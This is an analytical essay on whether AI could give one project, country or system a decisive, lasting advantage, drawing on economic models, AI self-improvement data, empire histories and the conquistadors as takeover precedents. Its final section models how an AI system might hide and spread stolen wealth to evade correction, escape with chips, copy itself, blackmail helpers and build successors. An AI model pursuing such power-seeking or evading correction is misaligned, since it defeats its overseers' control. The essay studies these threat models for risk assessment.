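In a soft takeoff, AI would change the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster, with many companies and countries taking part. People who expect this usually doubt that one project could gain the ability to dominate the world, because they think its rivals would always be close behind. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued that they were too confident. He put the chance that one project would gain that ability at 30 per cent or more,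 even in a soft takeoff.

He started from military history, claiming that several times in the last 300 years the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860, once navies had iron-hulled steamships. If progress ran 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between four months and three years would equal 30 years of progress at the historical pace, and technology companies often have leads of that length.

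The leader would also have to keep its lead. In Kokotajlo's simple model, each project can keep its discoveries secret or publish them for everyone to use, so the project with the most secrets always has the most ideas to work with. It can pull away from each of its rivals even if together they discover more than it does. He expected secrets to keep well, because leaks and spying would still happen at human speed. Even with spies in the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union built its first bomb four years after the United States did. Investors could fund the project in the meantime, so it would not have to sell products that rivals could copy.

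In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo retracted a key step, the claim that such a lead had a reasonable chance of lasting. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a leader has 100 secret ideas, a follower has none, and both gain 100 published ideas a year. The follower needs a year to have as many ideas as the leader has now, so the leader is a year ahead. If published ideas arrive ten times as fast, the follower needs only about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need 1,000 secrets.

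The faster pace that makes a short lead valuable also shortens the lead. At ten times the normal pace, three years would bring as much progress as 30 years did before, but a lead that used to last three years would last about four months. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years in the twentieth century. He still thinks that a 30-year lead was once enough for domination, and that leads of a few months to three years are common.

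How much the lead shrinks depends on how much the leader relies on other people's ideas. In Kokotajlo's example, the leader makes only 10 per cent of its new discoveries itself. He thinks a single company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

If each project relies entirely on its own work, the lead in time doesn't shrink at all. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Hyperbolic growth, which the growth equation produces with an exponent of 2, gives an exact version of this. The equation's solution is:

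Y = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

Here Y0 is the starting size and t is the time in years. The table uses k = 0.1 and starting sizes of 2 and 1.

| Year | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Year when the follower reaches the leader's present size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 9 |
| 4.9 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 9.9 |

The ratio of the leader's size to the follower's rises from 2 to 51, even though the follower is always exactly five years behind. The lead is therefore constant when measured in time but runaway when measured in size.

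Both measures matter for domination, because the ratio shows how badly the follower would lose a contest today and the delay shows how long the leader has to force one. Suppose both sides stop growing at 100 because technology has reached its limits. The leader is then at least ten times as large as the follower for about four and a half years, from the middle of year 4 to year 9. By year 9.9 the two are equal. To make its advantage permanent, the leader would have to use those years to hold the follower back or take something the follower could not later recover.

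### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Writing for Forethought in 2025, Tom Davidson asked whether a country could become dominant by growing, without attacking anyone. Today a country can't use extra output to produce more workers quickly. If AI and robots could do all the work, a country could spend its output on more of them, and they would produce more output. Davidson argues that this loop would make growth faster and faster, though he notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much. If growth became hyperbolic, with the growth rate rising as an economy gets larger, the largest economy would grow fastest and end up with nearly all of the world's output.

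Trade complicates this, because countries that trade extensively grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the other countries traded with one another, they would form an economy three times its size and outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with allies, to stay ahead.

Davidson thinks the United States could reach about 70 per cent of world output if AI did for it what the Industrial Revolution did for Britain, whose share rose eightfold. The American share is 25 per cent, so it can't rise eightfold, but the ratio of American output to everybody else's could rise from 1:3 to 8:3, which would give the United States 73 per cent of the total. America and its allies together already produce more than half.

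A country with a bare majority of world output would take a long time to reach nearly all of it. If the growth exponent is 2, a country that starts with 51 per cent has to grow about 2,400-fold before it produces 99 per cent, compared with about 74-fold for a country that starts with 70 per cent.

No country makes everything it needs, which gives the followers some leverage. A leader that stopped trading would have to rediscover, for example, how ASML builds its chip-making machines. Davidson supposes that a sudden break might cut everyone's output to a third. The leader would still have its majority of world output, and if economies were doubling every year or faster, it would soon recover. It could also use the threat of a break to win terms of trade that let it keep growing faster than the rest.

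This reply works only if the break reduces both sides' output by about the same proportion. If a leader with 60 per cent of total output lost two-thirds of its output while the other countries lost half of theirs, the two sides would then produce the same amount.

Davidson finds diffusion, the spread of the leader's technology to others, the most convincing objection. Copying is easier than inventing, and Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades partly by adopting technology that already existed. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made it much easier for others to build similar models. Rivals can train their own systems on the answers of any model they can buy access to, and they can take apart a robot or a phone to learn how it works.

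Companies in the leading country would also have strong reasons to spread its technology. AI is most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and human workers, most of which are in other countries. American AI companies might therefore compete to help German manufacturers build robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that make America richer. Davidson thinks it might do so if a small group had seized power and wanted to dominate the world, or if America and its allies were trying to outgrow authoritarian countries. Export controls on AI chips are already a step in that direction.

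The last objection is that refusing to trade with the followers would set a precedent. If 100 people each control an equal share of output, 51 of them could trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to take the first step. Davidson doubts that this would protect the followers, because a shared ideology could hold a coalition together and a national government can stop its own citizens from splitting off.

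He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, coordinated effort to prevent diffusion, and he is unsure whether any country would make that effort. He adds that the lead might end once technology reached its limits and the others caught up, as the follower does in the example above, but that resources in space could make the lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so almost all of it is available only in space. If a country with 90 per cent of world output claimed 90 per cent of the solar system, it would keep that share even after its rivals had equally good technology.

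Davidson considers it unlikely, though surprisingly plausible, that a single company could also outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI. If it then acquired $1 trillion of factories and robots, it would have to overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion before a rival caught up in AI. Nine doublings would bring it to $512 trillion, so a nine-month lead would be enough only if its factories and robots could double every month. He originally estimated that they would take about a year to double just after AI could do all human work. He later decided that the company's AI might be much better than that by the time it mattered, which made success more plausible.

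In an exchange with Davidson, Kokotajlo argued that diffusion would be much easier to stop. If the leader's technology advanced a hundred times faster than normal, engineers elsewhere would still need months to take a product apart and learn how it worked. In six months, the leader would make 50 years of ordinary progress. Spying would also become harder once AI systems did the research, because hardly any humans would know the secrets.

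Davidson answered that the followers would have capable AI too, and that it should speed up copying as much as inventing. Six months of copying would then take about two days. The disagreement is mostly about how good the followers' AI would be. Kokotajlo had in mind a leader whose AI was far better than anybody else's, while Davidson expected followers to use only slightly worse AI, or to buy it from the leader's own companies. AI developers now sell their models abroad, but they could keep the best ones for themselves.

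### RAND's model of two economies

Davidson treats diffusion as an obstacle that a leader must remove. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) treats it as one of several forces whose strength nobody knows. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a regime in which economic feedback widens a lead until the follower can no longer restore the balance. Such an advantage need not give the leader power to coerce.

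The model follows three gaps between a leading economy and a following one: the quality of their AI technology (x), how widely they use it (z), and the hardware they have to run it on (h). Each gap is a logarithm, so it stays constant when the ratio between the two economies does. A gap of 1 means that the leader has 2.7 times as much as the follower, and a gap of 4.6 means a hundred times as much. Once any initial head start has faded, the gaps change as follows:

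dx/dt = λx·x + β·(z or h, whichever is smaller)

dz/dt = ρ·x + λz·z − τ·(z − h, if z is larger)

dh/dt = μ·y + λh·h

In the first equation, which describes technology, λx determines how the technology gap affects its own growth. This coefficient is negative if followers copy faster than the leader can use its AI to build better AI, and positive if they copy more slowly. The leader also learns to improve its AI by using it, at a rate β, but only as far as its hardware allows.

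In the second equation, better technology encourages wider use at a rate ρ. Followers adopt AI too, so λz is negative, and a shortage of hardware slows the leader at a rate τ. In the third equation, the leader spends part of its extra income on hardware at a rate μ, where y is the income gap. As followers build their own hardware, λh pulls the hardware gap back towards zero.

A leader can pull away in this model even if λx is negative and its technology spreads. Wider use improves the technology, and better technology leads to wider use. When hardware is plentiful, this flywheel overcomes the forces that close the gaps if:

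βρ > λx·λz

Suppose the gaps in technology and use are both 1, and λx and λz are both −0.2, so that each gap would initially shrink by 0.2 a year if left alone. If β and ρ are both 0.1, they add back 0.1 a year to each gap at first, and the economies slowly converge. If β and ρ are both 0.9, as in one of Sytsma's illustrations, they add back 0.9, so each gap starts widening at 0.7 a year, and the rate then increases.

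A shortage of hardware limits how fast the leader's advantage can compound, but it doesn't guarantee that the follower will catch up. The leader can spend its higher income on more hardware, use that hardware to run more AI, learn from the experience and earn still more. If investment responds slowly, the income gap takes longer to open, but it still opens where hardware is plentiful.

Since nobody knows the true values of these numbers, Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges. He ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, with head starts of 3 to 24 months. The economies converged in about 21 per cent of the runs. In about 51 per cent, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's. In the rest, the gap was still widening after 20 years, but the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer.

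A longer head start made a hundredfold gap between the economies more common. When investment responded quickly, the leader reached that gap in 46 per cent of runs with a three-month head start and in 62 per cent with a two-year one. The share of runs that converged hardly changed. In this model, the strength of the feedback determines whether the economies diverge, and the size of the early lead affects how far apart they are after 20 years.

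Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 per cent had a positive λx, meaning that the leader's technology was self-reinforcing. Investment in hardware drove the gap in 80 of the other runs, and the flywheel alone drove it in only two.

These percentages reflect the range Sytsma chose for λx, so they are not probabilities. He drew λx evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, which made it positive in 62.5 per cent of draws on average. Whenever λx is positive in this model, the economies diverge, because every other feedback either helps the leader or is too weak to prevent divergence. The range therefore ensured that most runs would diverge.

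The counts also give a rough estimate of how much the range matters. About 78 per cent of the runs with a positive λx reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the others. If λx had been positive in only a tenth of the draws and these rates had stayed the same, about 13 per cent of all runs would have reached that gap, instead of 51 per cent.

The evidence for the upper end of the range is thin. Sytsma started from an estimate that automating AI research would make software improve three to six times faster. He then assumed that a quarter of the leader's extra speed would remain after rivals copied its work. If only a twentieth remained, the same calculation would give an upper limit of about 0.1. The calculation also estimates how much the gap would widen each year, whereas the model multiplies λx by the existing gap. The two are equal only when the gap is 1. If the leader's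 extra speed does not keep rising with its lead, the calculation therefore overstates how fast a larger gap would grow.

Sytsma next tested what a follower could do after the leader had become five times as rich. The stronger of his two policies, which he calls full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains. Its most forceful version averted a hundredfold gap in 11.5 per cent of the runs with self-reinforcing technology and 92.8 per cent of the runs without it. The other policy, which limits where the leader can sell its AI, averted the gap in under 1 per cent and about 19 per cent of those runs respectively.

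The policy rarely succeeds against self-reinforcing technology partly because Sytsma assumed it has a small effect. Even the most forceful version lowers λx by only 0.06, so a run that starts at 0.3 drops to 0.24 and still diverges. Acting sooner helped more than acting forcefully, and denial that began while the gap was small averted the extreme outcome in about a quarter of such runs. The follower in the model also never tries harder as it falls further behind. Sytsma notes that if it did, the gap might settle at a very large size instead of growing without limit.

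He assumes that AI can do any work a human can, that it works reliably and that its owners stay in control of it. A version in which AI replaces human labour only imperfectly can still produce a decisive economic advantage. Every version assumes that the owners stay in control, so his results, like the market evidence, concern the owners of AI rather than AI systems themselves.

### Whether AI research feeds on itself

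The largest unknown in Sytsma's model is whether better AI helps its developer build still better AI faster than rivals can copy it. Researchers can now measure part of this, because AI systems already do some of the work of AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues set out how strongly better AI would have to speed up AI research for progress to keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration.

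The measure of progress here is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. Acceleration sustains itself if the growth exponent for this efficiency is above 1. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the exponent has been well below 1 because ideas get harder to find. AI research also has the intelligence feedback loop that Korinek and Vipra described, in which better AI speeds up the search for improvements. If past progress alone gave an exponent of 0.4 and this loop added 0.5, the total would be 0.9, and progress would slow down unless developers kept adding people and computers. If the loop added 0.7, the total would be 1.1, and progress would accelerate by itself. Even fully automated research would therefore not sustain acceleration if the remaining ideas were hard enough to find.

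Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch AI's capabilities index to estimate the loop's strength. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort, in people and computers, have each roughly tripled every year. A threefold gain in efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. For AI to sustain this pace without growth in people and computers, those 7 points would have to triple research effort, or raise it by about 15 per cent per point.

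The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Even if AI had given them no help in February 2025, a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, and technical workers in a wider survey reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. A twofold gain would be about 4 per cent a point.

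The threshold is as uncertain as the gains. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, counting every stage of development. If research effort still triples each year, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the engineers' 9 per cent. But research effort may be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If developers need more effort to make the same progress, the threshold rises.

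In a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The average gain since early 2025 may understate the current gain, because each new generation of AI has been more useful for research than the last.

An acceleration could also be short-lived. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power. If AI cuts the computing power one of them needs by a factor of a hundred, the total falls only by about half, and further work on that process reduces it very little. Progress then depends on the process that AI hasn't improved. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI research agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and mention several observers who think such agents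 have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. Shortages of data or of computing power for experiments could also end an acceleration.

The speed of progress is a poor guide to whether AI improvement has become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) borrows the reproduction number from epidemiology and uses it to compare the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the number is above 1, improvements compound from one generation of AI to the next. At 1.05, each improvement would lead to another 5% larger, so the effect would be only about 1.6 times as large after ten generations, which would be easy to miss. But a developer that keeps buying more computers can make rapid progress with a number well below 1.

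AI developers have published measures of their own, most of which are rising quickly. Claude now writes 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 per cent before the preview release of its coding tool, and each person produces eight times as much code, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article about the company's report. More code does not necessarily mean more discoveries, and a closer test compares Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025.

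At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of coding agents cost almost nothing in February 2026, about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August, according to a company chart that Willison (2026) reproduces. He guesses that the last jump came when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. This spending suggests that OpenAI finds the agents valuable, but it is an input to research, so a measure of the feedback would also need to count what the agents discovered.

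Even a self-sustaining acceleration wouldn't necessarily lengthen any developer's lead as measured in time. If every developer's research sped up in the same way, the followers could stay a few months behind while the gap between their systems' capabilities and the leader's became enormous, as in the hyperbolic example. Cunningham and colleagues give this as a reason small differences in technical skill between developers could become large differences in power. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control, in which case the developer with the lead might not benefit from it.

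## Whether political and military power feeds on itself

A country could become a hundred times richer than its rivals and still be unable to give them orders. Governments, rulers and armies compete directly for the power to command, so their history is better evidence than market shares of whether using that power increases it.

### Why feedback may be stronger in politics than in markets

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, the political scientist Paul Pierson (2000) argued that increasing returns are widespread in politics and often harder to reverse there than in markets. His first reason is that political success depends on what other people do. A worker with a bad boss can find another job alone, but a citizen who wants a different government needs many others to want it too. People therefore tend to back the side they expect others to back, which strengthens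 it. Coming second in politics may also be worth very little. The Mensheviks ended up with nothing after losing to the Bolsheviks in the Russian Revolution, whereas a firm with 30 per cent of a market can prosper.

New political organisations are expensive to set up, which favours existing ones. Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's research on American voluntary associations that had ever enrolled more than 1 per cent of the population. Of the 40 founded before 1900, ten were still above that level a century or more later. That is 25 per cent, compared with 13.6 per cent of the leading firms that Faccio and McConnell followed for about a century. The comparison is loose, because any number of associations can pass 1 per cent but only 20 firms can be in a top 20.

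Pierson's second reason is that political institutions bind everyone. People who object to a law can't opt out as a dissatisfied customer can, and the state will ultimately use force to make them comply. People learn skills, form organisations and make plans that suit the existing rules, so the rules become harder to change over time.

The third reason comes closest to the feedback argument about power. Whoever holds authority can use it to change the rules and gain more. For example, a governing party might draw the boundaries of ten districts with 100 voters each. If it put 60 of its supporters in each of six districts and 10 in each of the other four, it would win six of the ten seats with 400 of the 1,000 votes. Pierson argues that small differences in political resources can widen dramatically in this way. Eventually the weaker side may stop resisting because it expects to lose. Such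 power is hard to measure because its holder rarely needs to use it openly.

His last reason is that people learn slowly from political mistakes. A firm that makes a bad product soon sees its sales fall, but the harm from a bad policy may take years to appear, and even then it can be unclear which policy caused it. People also tend to accept evidence that fits their existing views and ignore the rest.

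Markets can correct errors in ways that politics mostly cannot. A badly run firm loses customers to a better one, but a state seldom faces a rival ready to take over its citizens. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that investors would rescue a superior technology because they could profit from its future success. Pierson replies that nobody can patent a better constitution. A politician who faces an election in two years also has little reason to make sacrifices now for benefits that come much later. Many political institutions are designed to be hard to change. The European Union requires unanimity for some decisions, and amending the American constitution takes several large majorities.

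These obstacles can also restrain the powerful. Officials who expect their opponents to win the next election sometimes create agencies that neither side can control. A king may let parliament control taxation because his subjects will invest more if he can't seize their wealth. Most of Pierson's mechanisms explain why political arrangements last, and a constitution, like the QWERTY keyboard, can outlast everyone who benefits from it. Only one mechanism, the use of authority to change the rules, directly strengthens whoever holds power. Pierson gives good reasons to expect this feedback but doesn't estimate its strength. He also notes that a government can sometimes force a switch that a market could not, as when Britain adopted the metric system. He thinks this is much less likely when switching is expensive.

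### How long empires last

Two studies found that old empires were no safer than young ones, although they should have been if power reliably brought more power. Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, studied 41 ancient empires, which lasted about 220 years on average, and found that their risk of collapse did not depend on their age. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, found the same for 168 empires, which lasted 298 years on average. On his figures, an empire has about a 71 per cent chance of surviving the next century, whether ten years old or five hundred. Listed companies also face a roughly constant risk of disappearing.

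A few empires may be exceptions. Elam, in what is now Iran, and the Pandyan dynasty of southern India each lasted around 2,000 years. If the risk of collapse were constant, we would expect none of the 168 empires to last that long. But how long an empire lasted depends on how historians count. In Ciliberti's data, the Roman and Byzantine empires are a single empire, while each Chinese dynasty is a separate one.

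In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) found that among 324 premodern states, the risk of ending rose steeply over about the first two centuries of a state's life and then levelled off. They suggest environmental damage, growing inequality and increasing complexity as possible causes. Incomplete records could explain part of the rise, because historians are more likely to overlook states that lasted only a few years, which would make young states look safer than they were. The studies disagree about young states, but none found that risk falls with age.

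They also differ on why states collapse. Ciliberti thinks large empires more often collapse because of a rare outside shock, such as an invasion or a climate crisis. Tim Kohler, one of Scheffer's co-authors, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that such events are often only triggers, and that their effect depends on a society's internal condition.

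Ciliberti also provides evidence on the growth exponent. He measured each empire's size by the number of modern countries it covered. The average empire started at about two-thirds of its maximum size, and its growth slowed as it approached that maximum. In his model, growth slows because pressure from neighbouring states increases as the empire expands. This pattern suggests an exponent below 1, but the measure of size is crude, and an average over many empires could hide a few that grew much faster.

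An empire without dangerous neighbours would escape that pressure, but it might not last any longer. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states in the Old World* describes a computer simulation in which growing rivals annexed about 70 per cent of states and the rest collapsed from within. The largest empires, which few rivals could invade, all collapsed from within. The simulation assumes that population growth eventually leaves any farming society with more members of the elite than positions for them, so internal collapse was built in. It shows how an empire could defeat every rival and still fall, but it doesn't show that real empires fell for this reason.

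An empire's end also does not always disperse its power. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) notes that the events Scheffer and colleagues counted range from a change of ruling elite to complete collapse. When a larger neighbour conquers a state, the conquest counts as an ending in the data, but it concentrates power, as when one company buys another. Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, found that the effective number of political entities has fallen over 5,000 years, so power became more concentrated even though its individual holders kept losing it.

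### Rulers and their successors

Rulers last for much less time than empires. In *Here today, gone tomorrow*, Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg found that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of 10 years. An emperor who had ruled for thirty years was therefore as likely to keep the throne for another year as one who had just taken it.

This does not rule out feedback. People are more likely to die as they get older, and if natural deaths became more common as reigns went on while the total risk stayed the same, the risk from other causes, such as overthrow, must have fallen. Reign lengths alone can't show whether this happened, because some emperors came to the throne as small children and others in middle age.

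In 1991, Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle found that the longer modern national leaders had held power, the less likely they were to lose it. This is probably partly because the weakest leaders lose power early, just as the weakest companies fail early.

Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) explains how a dictator could become safer as he gains power. At first he depends on allies, such as generals, who could remove him. He takes power in steps that are too small or too well hidden for his allies to risk a coup over. If he takes enough, they can no longer remove him. Power feeds on itself in this account, but many dictators never reach that point. Insiders removed about two-thirds of the dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008.

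Even a dictator whom nobody can remove eventually dies, but an AI system might not have this limit. Much of a dictator's power rests on personal loyalty and on the expectation that he will remain in charge, and a successor does not automatically inherit either. Naming an heir gives ambitious allies somebody else to gather around, but they may fight over the succession if he doesn't name one. Alexander the Great died in 323 BCE without an adult heir, and his generals fought over his empire and divided it. Hereditary monarchies reduce the problem by making the heir obvious, and a young heir has time to wait for the throne.

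### Coalitions against a rising power

Rivals may also unite against a state before it becomes too strong. According to balance-of-power theory, when one state threatens to dominate the others, they stop it by building up their own forces, copying its methods or forming alliances. The theory came largely from modern European history, in which coalitions defeated Napoleon and later Hitler. A country that outgrew the rest of the world economically might provoke a similar response, if the others recognised the danger in time.

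*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) looks for the same pattern outside modern Europe. Its companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), contains eight case studies, including Assyria and its neighbours, the Mediterranean during the rise of Rome, and China before its first emperor. In these cases, one state repeatedly came to dominate most of its region.

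Kaufman and colleagues draw on several explanations of why coalitions against a rising power fail. Every threatened state benefits if the others stop the rising power, so each is tempted to leave the fighting to them. Some join the stronger side for a share of the gains, or because they would rather submit than face destruction. States may also disagree about who the real threat is, or fear a nearby enemy more than a stronger one far away. The rising power can exploit all this by offering potential opponents separate deals.

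The longer rivals wait to unite against a leading state, the harder it becomes to stop. If one state has a strength of 40 and six rivals have 10 each, the rivals together outweigh it by 60 to 40, but if two of them stay neutral, the coalition only matches the leader. If the leader conquers one rival and can use all of that rival's strength, it equals the other five combined, at 50 each. After a second conquest it is ahead by 60 to 40. In China, the state of Qin faced six major rivals and conquered them one after another between 230 and 221 BCE.

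This feedback works only if the conqueror can use what it seizes. Robert Gilpin, whose theory Kaufman and colleagues describe, pointed out that wealth and power in farming societies came directly from control of land. A conqueror today might gain much less from an economy that depends on the skills and cooperation of its workers. People with a strong local identity are also more likely to rebel, which makes an empire harder to hold.

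The case studies support the premise that power can raise its holder's share, but not that the result lasts. Assyria was close to its greatest extent around 640 BCE, but the Babylonians and Medes destroyed its capital in 612. Dominance was also regional. Even Rome never conquered its powerful neighbour, the Parthian Empire.

Modern Europe avoided domination by a single state partly because powers from outside its core, notably Russia and the United States, joined the contest. A contest that already involves the whole world would have no outside powers left to join it. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory*, a Duck of Minerva review essay on four books, concludes that the stronger versions of the theory cannot survive the evidence. A weaker version might, in which states feel pressure to balance but do not always succeed. Resistance to growing power is therefore likely, but it may come too late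 or involve too few states.

### The conquistadors

Kokotajlo has argued that a takeover can start from a much smaller base than these empires had. His main examples, in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, are three European commanders. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. Between 1510 and 1515, Afonso de Albuquerque captured several ports important to Indian Ocean trade, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

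Kokotajlo was answering a claim he attributed to Christiano, Grace and others, that taking over the world requires more power than everyone else has combined. He thought the three commanders succeeded mainly through better technology and strategy. Cortés and Pizarro each seized an emperor and gave orders through him, so they could use an existing government without first defeating all its forces. Kokotajlo warned that he was not a historian and that one set of cases proves nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said he had since read more history and had not changed his overall opinion.

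One objection is that the conquests owed much to disease. Smallpox struck the Aztec capital in 1520, before Cortés besieged it. An epidemic probably also killed an earlier Inca emperor, and the civil war between his sons was just ending when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo replies that disease can't have been strictly necessary, because it played no part in Afonso's victories. Those victories show that a small force can win without an epidemic, but Afonso took ports, while Cortés and Pizarro brought down empires, so they may still have needed disease.

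Local allies are a more serious difficulty. Kokotajlo himself says that about 98 per cent of Cortés's army was native, so the force that defeated the Aztecs was not small. Many of these soldiers came from Tlaxcala, an enemy of the Aztecs that had fought Cortés before joining him. Kokotajlo counts recruiting allies as part of the precedent, since an AI system might also use human factions against one another. The case does show feedback, because each success gave more cities a reason to join what looked like the winning side. But Cortés's victory also depended on hostility he did not create, since the empire's subjects and neighbours already wanted to fight it.

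The alliance does not explain why the Spanish, rather than their Tlaxcalan allies, ended up in control of Mexico. Ships kept bringing more Spaniards while epidemics kept killing the native population, so disease may have mattered even more for keeping power than for winning it. An AI system that relied on human allies would need some comparable way to become stronger than those allies after the victory.

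The three cases are also all successes. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528 with similar weapons and ambitions, and only four reached Mexico alive. Estimating how often a small force can take over a large society would require counting the failed expeditions too.

None of the three commanders kept what he had won for long. The Spanish crown took the government of Mexico away from Cortés within a few years, rival Spaniards killed Pizarro in 1541, and the king of Portugal replaced Afonso in 1515, shortly before he died. Spain ruled Mexico for three centuries, but it was already one of Europe's strongest powers when Cortés set out.

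## Whether the mechanisms would work for an AI system

The fourth premise of the feedback argument is that an AI system could enter a loop of growing power and keep what it gains. How plausible this is depends on who ends up holding the power. Today, an AI system's owner can take whatever it earns and switch it off. That leaves it in a weaker position than Cortés, who conquered Mexico for a king who could dismiss him.

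The holder of power might be a single AI system, perhaps running as many copies, that takes power for itself, which is the scenario people most associate with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The holder might also be a person or small group that uses AI to seize power. Or AI systems from many developers might take over so much work and decision-making that people lose control, even though no system planned it. Evidence about one kind of holder may be of little use for understanding the others. For example, if a president used a million copies of a model to rig an election, the power would go to the president rather than the model.

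### What each feedback requires

Four feedbacks could help an AI system turn power into more power, but at present other parties control what each of them requires.

| Feedback | What it requires | Who has this now |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a skill cheaply | The model's files, and computers to run them on | The developer, or anyone with enough computers if the developer publishes the model |
| Reinvesting income | Property that others can't simply take | People, companies and governments |
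| Building better successors | Control of training, and successors that share the builder's aims | The developer controls training, but can't be sure of the aims |
| Users' dependence | The right to raise the price or withdraw the service | The developer |

A firm can spend its profits on a factory because the courts will stop anyone from seizing the factory. But if an AI system steals money or earns it without permission, whoever finds the money can take it away. Carlsmith calls this kind of response "correction". It might be easy, as when a developer notices that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts the system down. Removing a system could be very hard, though, if it has hacked into an unknown number of computers and copied itself onto them.

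Suppose a system doubles its hidden wealth every month, and each month there is a one in five chance that someone finds it. If all the wealth is in one place, the system loses everything when it is found. After a year, the system has a 7 per cent chance of holding 4,096 times what it started with and a 93 per cent chance of holding nothing. Now suppose it spreads the wealth over many hiding places, and finding one doesn't help anybody find the rest. It then loses about a fifth of its wealth each month and almost certainly ends the year with about 281 times what it started with. Spreading the wealth leaves the average outcome unchanged but makes the result much more predictable.

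A real case would probably fall in between, because investigators who find one hidden account learn how to look for others. Growth also makes hiding harder. Carlsmith points out that manufacturing and scientific research can need large facilities that people would notice. A system might pay, persuade or blackmail people to act for it, but a human partner could keep the money, and the system couldn't go to court to recover it.

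### Copies and successors

An AI system's clearest advantage over a human rival would be that it is easy to copy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that a human expert needs years of training and cannot be copied, whereas copying an AI system takes only the computing power to run it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) estimates that a single company could run 1 to 10 billion copies by 2030, if AI systems that match human experts need no more computation than a human brain.

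That company would have the copies, however, and a system that escaped from it would have to compete with them. Copying raises a holder's share only if its rivals have nothing as good to copy. Suppose an escaped system secures 1,000 AI chips while its developer runs the same model on a million. The developer can run a thousand times as many copies, and it can buy more chips openly. If both then grow at the same rate, the escaped system gets larger every month, but its share of their combined chips stays at about a tenth of 1 per cent.

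This reply assumes that the developer's copies would work for the developer. Carlsmith is most worried about a world in which nearly all the most capable systems seek power in unintended ways and also drive most economic and scientific growth. Different systems could share a fault if, for example, their developers all relied on the same flawed training method. If so, the million chips might not help the developer. An escaped system is therefore much more dangerous if many of the systems people would use to stop it share the fault that led it to escape.

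A system might also try to build a more capable successor. Training a leading model already takes enormous resources, and Carlsmith notes that improving on it could take even more, though training may become more efficient. The successor would also have to share the aims of the system that built it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill us all. As the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases it in his review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025), one of their core claims is that you can know how training shaped a mind and still know little about what it will want in other conditions.

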